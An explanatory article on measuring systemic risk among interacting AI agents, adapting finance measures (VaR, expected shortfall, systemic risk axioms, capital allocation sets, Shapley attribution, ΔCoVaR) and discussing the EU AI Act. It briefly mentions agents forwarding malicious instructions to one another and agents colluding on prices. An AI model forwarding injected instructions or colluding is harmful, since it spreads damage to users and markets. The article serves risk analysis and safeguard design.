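# Measuring systemic risk among interacting AI agents: the measures from finance and network science, and why they are hard to apply

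## What systemic risk is and what a measure of it has to specify

Systemic risk is the risk that connections between a system's members, or something they share, will cause a loss large enough to impair the whole system. The term comes from finance, where the system is usually a country's banks and markets and the standard example is the 2008 crisis. More recently, researchers have begun to study systemic risk among AI agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing an order, sending an email or changing code, rather than only answering questions. Most agents today run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Several agents that interact make up a multi-agent system, and "fleet" here means any population of agents considered together, whoever runs them.

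Financial writers disagree about what the definition should include. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) collects the main versions. Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to its parts. Schwarcz defines it as the risk that an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The EU regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as the risk of a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. Taken literally, Schwarcz's definition leaves out a case that matters a great deal for AI, in which one event hits a hundred members at once without spreading from one to another. The definition at the start of this section includes that case.

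Systemic risk is easy to confuse with systematic risk, which is the market-wide risk that an investor cannot remove by holding many different assets. When interest rates rise, for example, most share prices fall, and owning shares in two hundred companies instead of two gives little protection. The market still works, though. Systematic risk becomes systemic only if the shared exposure is heavy enough to stop the system from working.

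Systemic risk is also not the sum of the members' separate risks. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a small demonstration in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. On the same simulated road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the failure rate is not an estimate for real roads. But each driver was following its own rules, and both could well have passed if tested separately.

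### Common shock, contagion and feedback

Large joint losses can arise in three ways, and the measures in later sections differ mostly in which of these ways they can detect.

A common shock is a single event that hits many members of a system at once because they share something, without spreading from one member to another. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, mention a bad software update that reaches a whole fleet. Every agent that depends on the updated component goes wrong at once, even if the agents have never exchanged messages.

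Contagion is the spread of failure from one member to another along a connection. When a bank cannot repay its loans, the banks that lent to it lose money, and one of those may then fail as well. Among agents, the connection can be a message, as when one agent takes in a malicious instruction and forwards it to the next.

Feedback means that members react to the combined effect of everyone's actions, such as a price they all move. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume was almost eight times its level at the same hour the day before. According to later research cited by Hammond and colleagues, high-frequency trading programs contributed to this "flash crash" by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. The programs could contribute without malfunctioning or sending each other messages, because each responded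 to prices that all of them were moving.

Real episodes combine the three. For example, a bad update may cause many trading agents to sell at once, which lowers the price and leads agents that never received the update to sell too.

### Two fleets with the same average loss

Suppose two fleets each have 100 agents, and every agent has a 1% chance of failing over some period, with a loss of 1 unit if it does. The agents in fleet A fail independently, while those in fleet B all fail together or not at all. Both fleets lose 1 unit on average, and an auditor who inspected only one agent could not tell which fleet it came from.

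Finance has two common measures of bad outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio, or here a fleet, exceeds only with a stated small probability. The 95% VaR is the smallest loss for which the probability of losing that much or less is at least 95%. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over a stated fraction of the worst cases, which for the 95% ES is the worst 5%.

In fleet A, the chance of no failures is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%. The chance of exactly one failure is 37.0%, of two 18.5% and of three 6.1%. The 95% VaR is 3, because two or fewer failures occur in 92.1% of cases and three or fewer in 98.2%. The ES is the average number of failures in the worst 5% of cases. Cases with four or more failures make up 1.8 percentage points of that 5%, and cases with exactly three make up the other 3.2, so the ES is about 3.4.

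Fleet B loses nothing in 99% of cases, so its 95% VaR is 0. Its worst 5% of cases are the 1% in which it loses 100 and another 4% in which it loses nothing, so its average loss across them is 20.

| | Fleet A (independent) | Fleet B (all together) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| 95% VaR | 3 | 0 |
| 95% ES | about 3.4 | 20 |
| 99% VaR | 4 | 0 |
| 99% ES | about 4.4 | 100 |
| Chance that at least half the fleet fails | less than 1 in 10^70 | 1% |

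VaR therefore ranks the dangerous fleet as the safer one. Moving to the 99% level does not help, because fleet B's disaster has a probability of exactly 1% and still falls just beyond the cut-off. At any level above 99%, fleet B's VaR jumps from 0 to 100. An analyst who uses VaR has to know roughly how likely the disaster is before choosing the level, which is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

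ES ranks the fleets correctly, but it has two drawbacks. Its value for Fleet B is 20 units, an average of total failure and no loss, and Fleet B can never lose exactly that amount. Computing ES also requires estimating the probability and severity of the worst cases, for which data are scarcest.

ES also works better than VaR for comparing a fleet with single agents. One agent alone has a 95% VaR of 0 and a 95% ES of 0.2, because it loses 1 in a fifth of its worst 5% of outcomes. The individual ES figures of a hundred such agents add up to 20. Fleet A's actual ES is 3.4, and the difference is the benefit of its agents failing at different times. Fleet B gets no such benefit, so its ES is the full 20. If fleet A grew to 10,000 agents, its ES per agent would fall from 0.034 to about 0.012, close to the average loss of 0.01, while fleet B's would stay at 0.2 at any size. Nagaraj and Lee, who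 work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, derive a floor of this kind for agents that share one underlying model. Their numerical parameters are illustrative, and they leave fitting the theory to data from real deployments as an open problem.

### What a measure has to fix

Fleets A and B were easy to compare because the example fixed several choices in advance. Anyone measuring a real fleet has to make those choices first, and two people who choose differently can get very different numbers from the same agents.

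A measure of systemic risk has to specify who the system's members are. Banks are listed in a register, but for agents it is less clear whether to count running copies, customers' installations or underlying models. Ten thousand copies of one model could count as ten thousand members or as one. The word "agent" also has no sharp definition. Hammond and colleagues tend to reserve it for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and admit that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the term much more broadly, to include simple heating controllers, people and whole organisations.

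The connections come next, and they need a notation. An adjacency matrix is a table with one row and one column per member, whose entries state who can affect whom and how strongly. Take a drafting agent that writes code and a reviewing agent that checks the code and sends back corrections. Suppose that 80% of the trouble in the drafter at one step turns up in the reviewer at the next, and that 20% of the reviewer's trouble finds its way back:

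| | from the drafter | from the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **to the drafter** | 0 | 0.2 |
| **to the reviewer** | 0.8 | 0 |

If the drafter starts with 1 unit of trouble, the reviewer has 0.8 one step later, then the drafter has 0.16, then the reviewer has 0.128. Each round trip takes two steps and multiplies the trouble by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is equivalent to a factor of 0.4 per step. That factor is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some pattern of disturbance comes out of one step as λ times the same pattern. This matrix has the eigenvalues 0.4 and −0.4.

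If a wrong correction did more harm than the mistake behind it, the 0.2 might instead be 1.8. A round trip would then multiply the disturbance by 1.44, the spectral radius would be 1.2, and the same single unit would become 0.8, 1.44, 1.15, 2.07 and so on upward. A small disturbance dies out if the spectral radius is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, until something outside the table stops it. Looking at one entry at a time would not have shown this, because the drafter's effect on the reviewer is 0.8 in both versions.

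The spectral radius describes only long-run growth. If the drafter passed fifty times its own trouble to the reviewer and the reviewer sent nothing back, the spectral radius would be 0, yet one unit of trouble in the drafter would produce 51 units in total, counting the original one.

A measure also has to specify what counts as a loss and how to combine losses. The example added up the "units" that the two fleets lost. Addition is one aggregation function, a rule that turns the losses of all members into one loss for the system, and it fits badly where the fiftieth failure does more harm than the first. What to count also depends on the field. Darius and colleagues compare a coordinated computer-virus attack on an electricity network with one on a gas network. The first may cause a nearly instant blackout, while after the second there is still gas in the pipes. They conclude from such cases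 that systemic risk is always specific to a domain. If they are right, anyone applying a measure from banking to another system must first ask what that system is for and what would count as it no longer doing that. Banks can at least express their losses in money, while a fleet that books travel, triages patients and edits code has no common unit for its losses.

The time span can change the numbers greatly. Suppose that fleet B's 1% chance of total failure applies to each working day, independently of the day before, and that its owners restore it every night. The 95% VaR for a day is still 0. Over a year of 250 working days, the chance of at least one total failure is about 92%, and the 95% VaR is 500 units, or five total failures. Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout, from slow erosion, such as political polarisation on social media. A daily figure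 would miss slow erosion because no single day is especially bad.

Last, a measure has to specify which of at least three things it describes: the fragility of the whole system, one member's contribution to the system's losses, or one member's vulnerability when others are in trouble. Suppose a dispatcher hands out work to 99 other agents, fails 1% of the time, and stops all the others when it does, and the others never fail by themselves. This fleet's losses have the same distribution as fleet B's, so its VaR and ES are the same too. But here the dispatcher causes all the losses, and the other 99 agents are fully exposed to its failures. A more reliable dispatcher would reduce this fleet's losses, but it wouldn't help fleet B if fleet B's joint failures came from a bad update. A measure of fragility can therefore be correct without identifying what to repair, which is one reason finance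 also has measures of contribution such as ΔCoVaR. ΔCoVaR compares the system's VaR when one institution is in distress with the system's VaR when that institution is in its normal state.

### Where the worry about AI agents comes from

The report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, is the fullest early statement of the worry. It describes three ways in which groups of agents fail: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals end up in conflict, or agents cooperate when they should not, as in price-fixing. It also lists seven risk factors for these failures, two of which, network effects and destabilising dynamics, cover most of what a measure of systemic risk would have to capture.

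The report's discussion of network effects covers errors that grow as they pass from agent to agent, changes in who is connected to whom, and agents that fail alike because they run on a few similar models. According to the report, AI is likely to change networks in three ways. Networks can be larger because software is easy to copy, interactions can be faster because agents act quickly, and connections can be denser because general-purpose agents can deal with almost anyone.

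A small experiment illustrates the first problem. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, and GPT-3.5 rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles. GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions from the original articles, but fewer than 60% from the eighth rewrites. Both models are long out of date, and current ones may lose much less. The rewrites also formed a single chain, without branches or loops, so the experiment shows decay along a path and not how errors spread across a network.

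In discussing destabilising dynamics, the report treats a group of adapting agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how the agents' behaviour changes over time in response to one another. Such systems can settle down, but they can also run in cycles, behave chaotically, or switch abruptly from one state to another after a small change. The report's main example is the flash crash, which it uses largely to show that automated traders have to act much faster than the people who oversee them, leaving those people little time to step in when something goes wrong.

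Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test today's AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact with each other. They call for new ways of evaluating agents in groups but do not propose a number for the risk.

In December 2025, Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin examined the subject with an explicit focus on consequences for society. They work through two imagined scenarios. In the first, AI agents trade and manage power in a smart electricity grid, which could lead to herding, volatile prices and silent price-fixing. In the second, agents in social welfare gradually begin scoring people, although nobody set up a scoring system. They also use an existing classification of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole that nobody can deduce from its individual parts. They identify one type as a likely source of systemic risk,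 a feedback loop between the whole and its parts in which every signal pushes in the same direction, as in a nuclear chain reaction. For example, AI-written errors fill the web, and developers then train the next models on them.

The study produces a taxonomy of risks. It uses the usual technical definition of risk, in terms of the probability of an event and the extent of its impact, but it identifies and sorts risks without measuring them. That is a reasonable place to start for a field this young, though it leaves open which risks are large. A herding problem that costs each household a few cents is on the same list as one that takes down the grid.

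### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

European law already defines systemic risk from AI, but in a different sense. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the term to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. As Hacker and colleagues set out, Article 3(65) requires that the risk be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that others build on it. According to the Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach.

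In practice, the law relies heavily on the amount of computation used to train a model. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). This rule is still in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. Article 51 also lets the European Commission change the threshold as technology develops and classify a model as posing systemic risk by its own decision. The amending act of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, changed some definitions in Article 3 but not the one for systemic risk.

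The Act can therefore label a model as a systemic risk before anyone has connected it to anything, and its definition may not cover a thousand small agents that run an electricity market together.

This is close to the central complaint of Hacker and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher. They argue that the Act contradicts decades of finance research, in which systemic risk concerns how components interact rather than the properties of each one. They say the threshold can miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that hardly anyone relies on. They also object to the comparison with the most advanced models, because an older model can drop out of the class when a better one appears, even though its users, uses and faults have not changed.

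Much depends on how the word "specific" is read. On the reading they find most convincing, though not the one they would prefer, a risk counts as systemic only if it is markedly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Even a severe danger would not count if it were equally great in old and new models. They propose separating two questions that the Act conflates: what systemic risk is, and which companies should have extra duties because of it. A compute threshold can be a sensible way to decide which companies have those duties, since it is clear and spares small firms, but it does little to define systemic risk.

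They propose replacing the Act's definition with four criteria: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective and exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether complexity lets it cascade. They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise. One is the joint failure of several models, which includes parallel failures across many autonomous agents.

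The complaint about interaction seems right. In the 2x2 matrix above, the danger lay in the loop, and inspecting the drafter alone would not have found it. The proposed criteria are harder to use, because none of them comes with a scale or a cut-off. Hacker and colleagues apply them to large-scale discrimination, false statements by language models and AI's environmental damage, and all three qualify. It is difficult to say what would fail the test, or which of two fleets is riskier. Anyone with the training records can check the Act's threshold, but it has almost nothing to do with how agents affect one another.

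## Turning many losses into one figure for the whole system

A fleet's possible losses form a table with one row per member and one column per scenario, where a scenario is one way the period could turn out. To measure systemic risk, we first combine the members' losses within each scenario, then reduce the results across scenarios to a single number. VaR and ES do only the second step. For fleets A and B, the first step was simple addition.

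Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, worked out when a measure separates into these two steps. They write about banks, but Moallemi says in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk* that the mathematics works for any system whose risk lies in the collective behaviour of a set of agents, in the economist's broad sense of the word.

### The axioms

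Chen and colleagues give five axioms, which are conditions that a regulator might reasonably impose on a measure ρ. One of them, convexity, has two parts. Let X be the table of losses, with profits counted as negative losses, and let X(ω) list every member's loss in scenario ω. For any list of losses x, let r(x) be the risk of a system that suffers exactly x in every scenario.

| Axiom | In symbols | What it rules out |
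|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≥ Y in every cell, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) | The variance, which is zero for a huge but certain loss |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(aX) = aρ(X) for every a ≥ 0 | Counting failures, because doubling every loss need not double the count |
| Preference consistency | If r(X(ω)) ≥ r(Y(ω)) in every scenario, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) | Adding up risks calculated separately for each member |
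| Outcome convexity | ρ(aX + (1 − a)Y) ≤ aρ(X) + (1 − a)ρ(Y) for 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | VaR of the total loss |
| Risk convexity | If r(Z(ω)) = a·r(X(ω)) + (1 − a)·r(Y(ω)) in every scenario, then ρ(Z) ≤ aρ(X) + (1 − a)ρ(Y) | Preferring a gamble between two systems to their scenario-by-scenario average |
| Normalisation | ρ = n if each of n members loses 1 in every scenario | Nothing of substance, since it only fixes the scale |

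Convexity requires that diversifying not increase the measured risk, and VaR can violate this. Suppose one system loses 100 in a scenario with a 4% probability, and another loses 100 in a different scenario with the same probability. Each has a 95% VaR of 0. A half-and-half mixture of them loses 50 with a probability of 8%, so its 95% VaR is 50.

Chen and colleagues introduced the axiom of preference consistency, which follows from monotonicity when a system has only one member. It requires a measure to rank two lists of losses the same way in every scenario, whatever happens in the others. Two systems, each with two agents and two equally likely days, show how a measure can violate it. In the first, the same agent loses 1 unit on both days. In the second, the agents take turns losing 1 unit. Adding up each agent's worst-day loss gives 1 for the first system and 2 for the second. But this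 method treats the two agents' losses as equally bad on any given day, so the axiom requires it to give both systems the same risk. The sum of individual ES figures, which was 20 for both fleet A and fleet B, violates the axiom in the same way.

During an epidemic, the failure of a hospital's triage agent may be worse than the failure of a payments agent, while on an ordinary day the reverse may be true. A measure that satisfies the axiom cannot reflect this change unless the losses in the table already do.

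Chen and colleagues do not require cash invariance, a usual condition for measures of a single firm's risk, under which an extra certain loss of 1 raises the risk by exactly 1. They leave it out to allow measures based on the price of deposit insurance, which does not change one for one with a certain loss.

Their main theorem is that a measure satisfies all the axioms exactly when it has the form

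ρ(X) = ρ₀(Λ(X(1)), Λ(X(2)), …, Λ(X(k))).

Here Λ is the aggregation function for a single scenario. The base risk measure ρ₀, an ordinary one-variable measure such as ES, turns the k combined losses into one figure. Both Λ and ρ₀ must be monotone, positively homogeneous and convex.

The proof constructs both parts from ρ. It sets Λ(x) equal to r(x), the risk of suffering x for certain. It then defines ρ₀ of a row of combined losses as the ρ of any system with those combined losses. Many systems may fit, but preference consistency guarantees that they all have the same ρ. This step doesn't use convexity, and Chen and colleagues show that the split holds without it, which allows VaR again. *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (Hoffmann, Meyer-Brandis and Svindland, 2016) obtains a similar split from even weaker axioms.

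### Four aggregation functions and two designs

The theorem leaves the choice of Λ open, and that choice can decide which of two designs looks safer. Suppose an operator can run three trading agents on different strategies (the varied design) or on the same strategy (the uniform design). Each agent has a reserve of 2 units and fails if it loses more than that. Unspent reserves can cover another agent's losses, but profits cannot. Both designs break even on 95% of days. On the other 5%, one agent in the varied design loses 10 units, one breaks even and one gains 4, while each agent in the uniform design loses 3.

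| Aggregation function | Varied design | Uniform design | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of profits and losses | 6 | 9 | Varied |
| Losses above each agent's reserve | 8 | 3 | Uniform |
| Number of failures | 1 | 3 | Varied |
| Shortfall to outsiders | 4 | 3 | Uniform |

The shortfall to outsiders is the loss left after all 6 units of reserves are used up. Because the bad days are exactly the worst 5%, each figure in the table is also the 95% ES. The figures therefore differ only because each uses a different Λ.

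The varied design has the smaller total loss only because the sum subtracts one agent's profit of 4 from another's loss. Chen and colleagues object to such netting because a regulator usually cannot use one firm's profits to cover another's losses. If Λ adds up only the losses, the varied design scores 10 and the other design 9, so the varied design ranks as riskier.

Of the four functions in the table, only the sum satisfies all the axioms. The two that subtract reserves fail positive homogeneity, because doubling a loss more than doubles the part above a fixed reserve. The same axiom excludes the standard model of debt clearing between banks, where a bank can default on no more than it owes. Counting failures also breaks convexity, because losses of (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) each involve one failure, but their average, (5, 5, 0), involves two. It seems more sensible to give up positive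 homogeneity than the functions that violate it, since a system's reserves are finite and the split into Λ and ρ₀ does not need that axiom.

A regulator may also consider one large loss worse than many small ones. Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber (2015), in *Measures of Systemic Risk*, test a function that adds up e^(2x) − 1 for each member's loss x. They point out that it gives firms an incentive to split up. One member that loses 2 contributes about 53.6, while two members that lose 1 each contribute only about 12.8 together. Splitting a bank takes years of legal work, but an operator could split one agent into ten in an afternoon, so a measure of this kind would be easy to game unless someone first defined what counts as a member.

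An aggregation function can also account for how the members are connected. In one example from Chen and colleagues, each link in a network loses some capacity, and Λ is the smallest resulting reduction in the flow from start to finish. If two agents each lose capacity for 3 orders an hour, the system loses 3 orders an hour when every order passes through both agents, and 6 when they handle separate orders.

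### Adding protection before the losses combine

So far Λ has acted on losses that have already happened. With ES or VaR as the base measure, the result is the amount of money that would make the combined loss acceptable afterwards, which Feinstein and colleagues interpret as the cost of a bailout. Capital requirements instead give each bank a cushion in advance, which may stop a loss from reaching anyone else.

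Feinstein and colleagues therefore subtract protection from each member's losses before applying Λ. Let m = (m₁, …, mₙ) be the protection given to each of the n members. In terms of losses, their measure is

R(X) = {m : Λ(X − m) is acceptable}.

This risk measure is the set of all allocations of protection that make the system's risk acceptable. The test for acceptability can be any criterion based on a one-variable measure, such as a limit on expected shortfall (ES).

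A two-agent example shows the difference. A gateway agent and a worker agent each face a loss of 6 in the one bad scenario. Λ is the total loss that protection does not cover, and the regulator accepts at most 4. The agents do not affect each other in the separate system, but in the connected system the worker also suffers any uncovered loss at the gateway. Each row below uses 8 units of protection.

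| Protection (gateway, worker) | Uncovered loss, separate | Uncovered loss, connected |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 6 |
| (2, 6) | 4 | 8 |
| (0, 8) | 6 | 10 |

The smallest acceptable total is 8 units in both systems, so they count as equally risky under a measure that gives only this number. But the sets of acceptable allocations are quite different. The separate system allows a wide range of ways to divide the 8 units, while the connected one allows only (6, 2). In the connected system, if the gateway has m₁ units, between 2 and 6, the worker needs 14 − 2m₁, so each unit missing at the gateway requires two more at the worker. If the gateway belongs to another company that will protect it with no more than 4 units, the connected system needs 10 in total and the separate one still needs only 8.

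Combining the losses first gives 8 for the separate system and 14 for the connected one. The total reflects the connection but doesn't show where protection should go. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) points out that if protection is added after aggregation, the set of acceptable allocations contains no more information than the single number, because every division of the right total is acceptable. The connected system needs the extra 6 units because protection is added only after the gateway's loss has spread.

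Feinstein and colleagues simulated a network of 10 large and 90 small firms that owe money to one another and to society. When they raised the chance of a link between any two large firms from 10% to 60%, the network needed more capital, whatever amount the small firms held. But the allocation with the lowest total capital then required less from the large firms, whose added links had raised the risk, and more from the small ones. The researchers conclude that single-number measures can be misleading.

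A regulator still has to choose one allocation from the set of acceptable ones. Feinstein and colleagues do this by assigning a weight to each member's capital and choosing the allocation with the lowest weighted total. The result depends heavily on the weights. In one of their networks, giving the two groups equal weight requires about 10.2 units from each large firm and 5.7 from each small one. Giving every firm equal weight changes this to 25.1 and 1.3, with the same network and standard of acceptability. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (2025) explores dividing the requirement through a game among the banks instead.

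The sets also take a lot of computation. With ten members and 20 possible levels of protection for each, there are about 10 trillion combinations. The algorithm in *Measures of Systemic Risk* can skip many of them, but for larger systems Feinstein and colleagues still recommend sorting members into a few groups with equal requirements. This grouping is reasonable for a fleet with thousands of copies of three kinds of agent, but less so if every customer has configured its agent differently.

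Biagini, Fouque and colleagues developed a closely related measure at about the same time in *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015). Their measure is the smallest total amount of cash that secures the system, when the way it is divided can depend on what happens. If exactly one of two agents will lose 6 units and nobody knows which, fully protecting each agent in advance takes 12 units, while a shared pool that goes to the loser takes 6. The pool only helps if the cash can reach the right agent in time.

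### Dividing the risk among the members

Attribution means dividing a system's total risk among its members. Chen and colleagues do this with "shadow prices". The shadow price of a member's loss in a scenario is the rise in systemic risk if that member lost slightly more in that scenario. To get a member's share, they multiply its loss in each scenario by the shadow price and add the results. For the varied trading design, with the sum as Λ and 95% ES as ρ₀, only losses on the bad days have a nonzero shadow price. The agents' shares are 10, 0 and −4, which sum to the total of 6. The last share is negative because that agent's profits on the bad days reduce the system's loss.

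The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, takes a different route. Imagine that the members join the system one at a time, and charge each one for the risk it adds on arrival. A member's Shapley value is its average charge over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every group S that does not include member i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the risk of a system with only that group in it.

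Suppose a planning agent has a bug and sends bad instructions to a payments agent and a records agent, which carry them out as designed. The planner does no harm alone, and the other two do no harm without it. The planner and the payments agent together create a risk of 12, and the planner and the records agent create a risk of 6. All three together create a risk of 15 rather than 18, because some of the damage overlaps.

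| Order of joining | Planner | Payments | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, payments, records | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Planner, records, payments | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Payments, planner, records | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Records, planner, payments | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Payments, records, planner | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Records, payments, planner | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **8** | **5** | **2** |

The calculation assigns almost half the risk, 7 units out of 15, to two agents that did what their designers intended. It uses only the risk with and without each agent, so it can't identify where the fault was. The table could be the same if the planner had worked correctly and the fault had been a missing check in the payments and records agents.

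The result also depends on what "without" an agent means. The calculation above switches the agent off. If we instead replace it with a faultless version of itself, the planner's share is all 15, because fixing the planner removes the harm and the other two agents have no faults to fix. But one could argue that a faultless payments agent would have refused a strange instruction, which would change the shares again. Turning contribution into blame requires a standard for what each agent should have done, which the loss figures do not provide.

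Chen and colleagues prove that their attribution never assigns a group of members more risk than the group would face as a system of its own. This fairness result relies on their axioms, under which joining two groups never creates more risk than the groups had separately. The result fails when interaction creates the harm. In the planner example, each agent has no risk alone, so no division of the 15 could satisfy the condition.

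Exact Shapley calculations are also impractical for large fleets, because they need v for every possible group, and 30 agents can form more than a billion groups. The Aumann–Shapley price is a continuous version for members that can take part in fractions, and Chen and colleagues show that it agrees with their shares when ρ is differentiable.

### Safeguards in place of capital

These measures all treat protection as money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital has no equivalent for harm done by AI agents, for three reasons. Such harm has no common unit. Protections are not interchangeable, since hours of human review cannot be converted into backups. Some harm is also irreversible, so no reserve can undo it.

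The last reason doesn't apply equally to all losses. One of their examples is a payment that nobody can reverse, but a bank with enough capital can reimburse the customer. The argument is much stronger for leaked medical records, because a hospital can't make them private again however much money it has.

Nagaraj and Lee replace the amount of capital with a list m of safeguard levels, and the capital requirement with the set of lists that keep the remaining harm acceptable. This set resembles the one in Feinstein and colleagues, except that safeguards do not subtract a fixed amount of harm. In one simulation of customer-service agents, extra review cuts the 99% VaR of financial loss by $4,056 per unit at first but only $589 per unit near saturation. About 53% of the simulated combinations of review and reversal are acceptable, but below a certain level of review, no amount of reversal makes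 the remaining harm acceptable.

They then add prevention, which makes an action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to take it. Their theorem is that, without prevention, even unlimited review and reversal leave an ES of at least

θ × min(1, p/(1 − τ)).

Here θ is the smallest irreversible loss, p is the probability that a customer session causes such a loss under the worst attacker considered, and τ is the level of the ES. With θ = $50,000, p of about 0.0059 and τ = 0.99, the lower bound on the ES is $29,708. The simulated ES is $147,979, higher because typical losses are well above $50,000. Both figures exceed the firm's assumed limit of $2,500, so under these assumptions prevention is necessary.

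The theorem assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action. By definition, reversal cannot undo such an action, but whether review can stop one is an empirical question, and in many systems it can. For example, a reviewer who sees a transfer before it goes out can block it. Review in the simulation described above blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, including irreversible ones. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a fraction q of irreversible actions, the bound shrinks to 1 − q times its original value.

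The paper's own numbers can be used to test how much this matters. If review blocks 90% of irreversible actions regardless of their size, the simulated $147,979 falls to about $14,800, still nearly six times the limit. Meeting the limit requires blocking at least 98.3%. Two reviewers who each catch 90% and make independent errors would let through 1%, leaving about $1,480, and no prevention would be necessary. If both reviewers ran on the same model and missed the same actions, the figure would stay at about $14,800. In the simulation where review can block irreversible actions, ES never gets below the limit either, partly because reviewers have limited capacity. The case for prevention therefore still holds for these illustrative parameters, but it depends on how many irreversible actions review can block.

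The distinction between review and prevention also depends partly on labels. Nagaraj and Lee count a safeguard as prevention if it sends irreversible actions through a separate, non-AI path with its own authorisation. A clerk who approves each transfer would then count as prevention, while a clerk who reviews the agent's transfers before they go out would count as review, though the two may do much the same job. In the cheapest acceptable mix of safeguards in their model, prevention removes about 99% of the irreversible harm. A clerk who wrongly approved 2% of the harmful transfers would leave an ES of about $2,960, which is over the limit under either label.

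## Measures based on how losses move together

The measures in the previous section start from a table of every member's loss in every scenario. Nobody has such a table for real banks, because the worst scenarios are rare and most have never happened. Researchers instead use share prices, which go back decades. A bank's shares fall when investors expect losses, usually well before the bank fails, so each past week can stand in for one scenario. The best-known measures that use these prices are ΔCoVaR, marginal expected shortfall (MES) and SRISK. All three relate one member's losses to the system's, but ΔCoVaR assumes that the member is in trouble, while MES and SRISK assume that the system is.

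### From the member to the system: ΔCoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, a paper they first circulated ten days before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, define CoVaR as the VaR of the whole system given the condition of one member. Let Xᵢ be member i's loss as a percentage of its market value, S the system's loss and q the chosen level, such as 99%. CoVaR is the number that satisfies

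Pr(S ≤ CoVaR | condition of i) = q.

ΔCoVaR is the difference between two such numbers, one for a member in distress and one for the same member in an ordinary week:

ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaR(given Xᵢ = VaRᵢ) − CoVaR(given Xᵢ = medianᵢ).

"Distress" here means that the member's loss equals its own VaR. A fixed loss, say 10%, would distort the comparison because it is a much more extreme event for a cautious bank than for a reckless one, so the cautious bank could look more dangerous.

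If the two losses follow a joint normal distribution, the formula becomes very short:

ΔCoVaRᵢ = ρ × σ_S × z.

Here ρ is the correlation between the member's loss and the system's, σ_S is the standard deviation of the system's loss, and z is the normal quantile, which is 2.326 at the 99% level. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2%, ΔCoVaR is 0.5 × 2% × 2.326, or about 2.3%. The system's 99% VaR is therefore about 2.3 percentage points higher when the member is in distress than when it has a median week.

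Real losses are not normal, so Adrian and Brunnermeier mainly use quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits a line to the average outcome, while quantile regression at 99% fits a line that about 99% of the outcomes fall below. The estimation has four steps:

1. Collect weekly share-price losses for the member and for a portfolio of all financial firms.
2. Read the member's median loss and its 99% VaR from its own record.
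3. Fit the 99% line of the system's loss against the member's loss, and call its slope b.
4. Multiply: ΔCoVaR = b × (VaR − median).

Suppose the member in the example has a standard deviation of 4%. Its VaR is then 9.3% above its median and the slope is 0.25, and multiplying the two again gives 2.3%. A fuller version of the regression also includes the previous week's market conditions, such as volatility and credit spreads, so the estimate can change over time.

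The method needs a lot of data. Adrian and Brunnermeier used weekly prices from 1971 to 2013 for 1,823 US banks, brokers, insurers and real estate companies, and left out any firm with fewer than 260 weeks of prices. Even the longest record, 2,209 weeks, has only 22 weeks in its worst 1%.

Multiplying ΔCoVaR by a firm's market value allows comparison between firms of different sizes. If a firm splits into ten identical clones, each clone has the same percentage ΔCoVaR as the original and a tenth of its dollar ΔCoVaR. The owner therefore gains nothing by splitting the firm, unlike under the exponential aggregation function in the previous section.

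### From the system to the member: MES and SRISK

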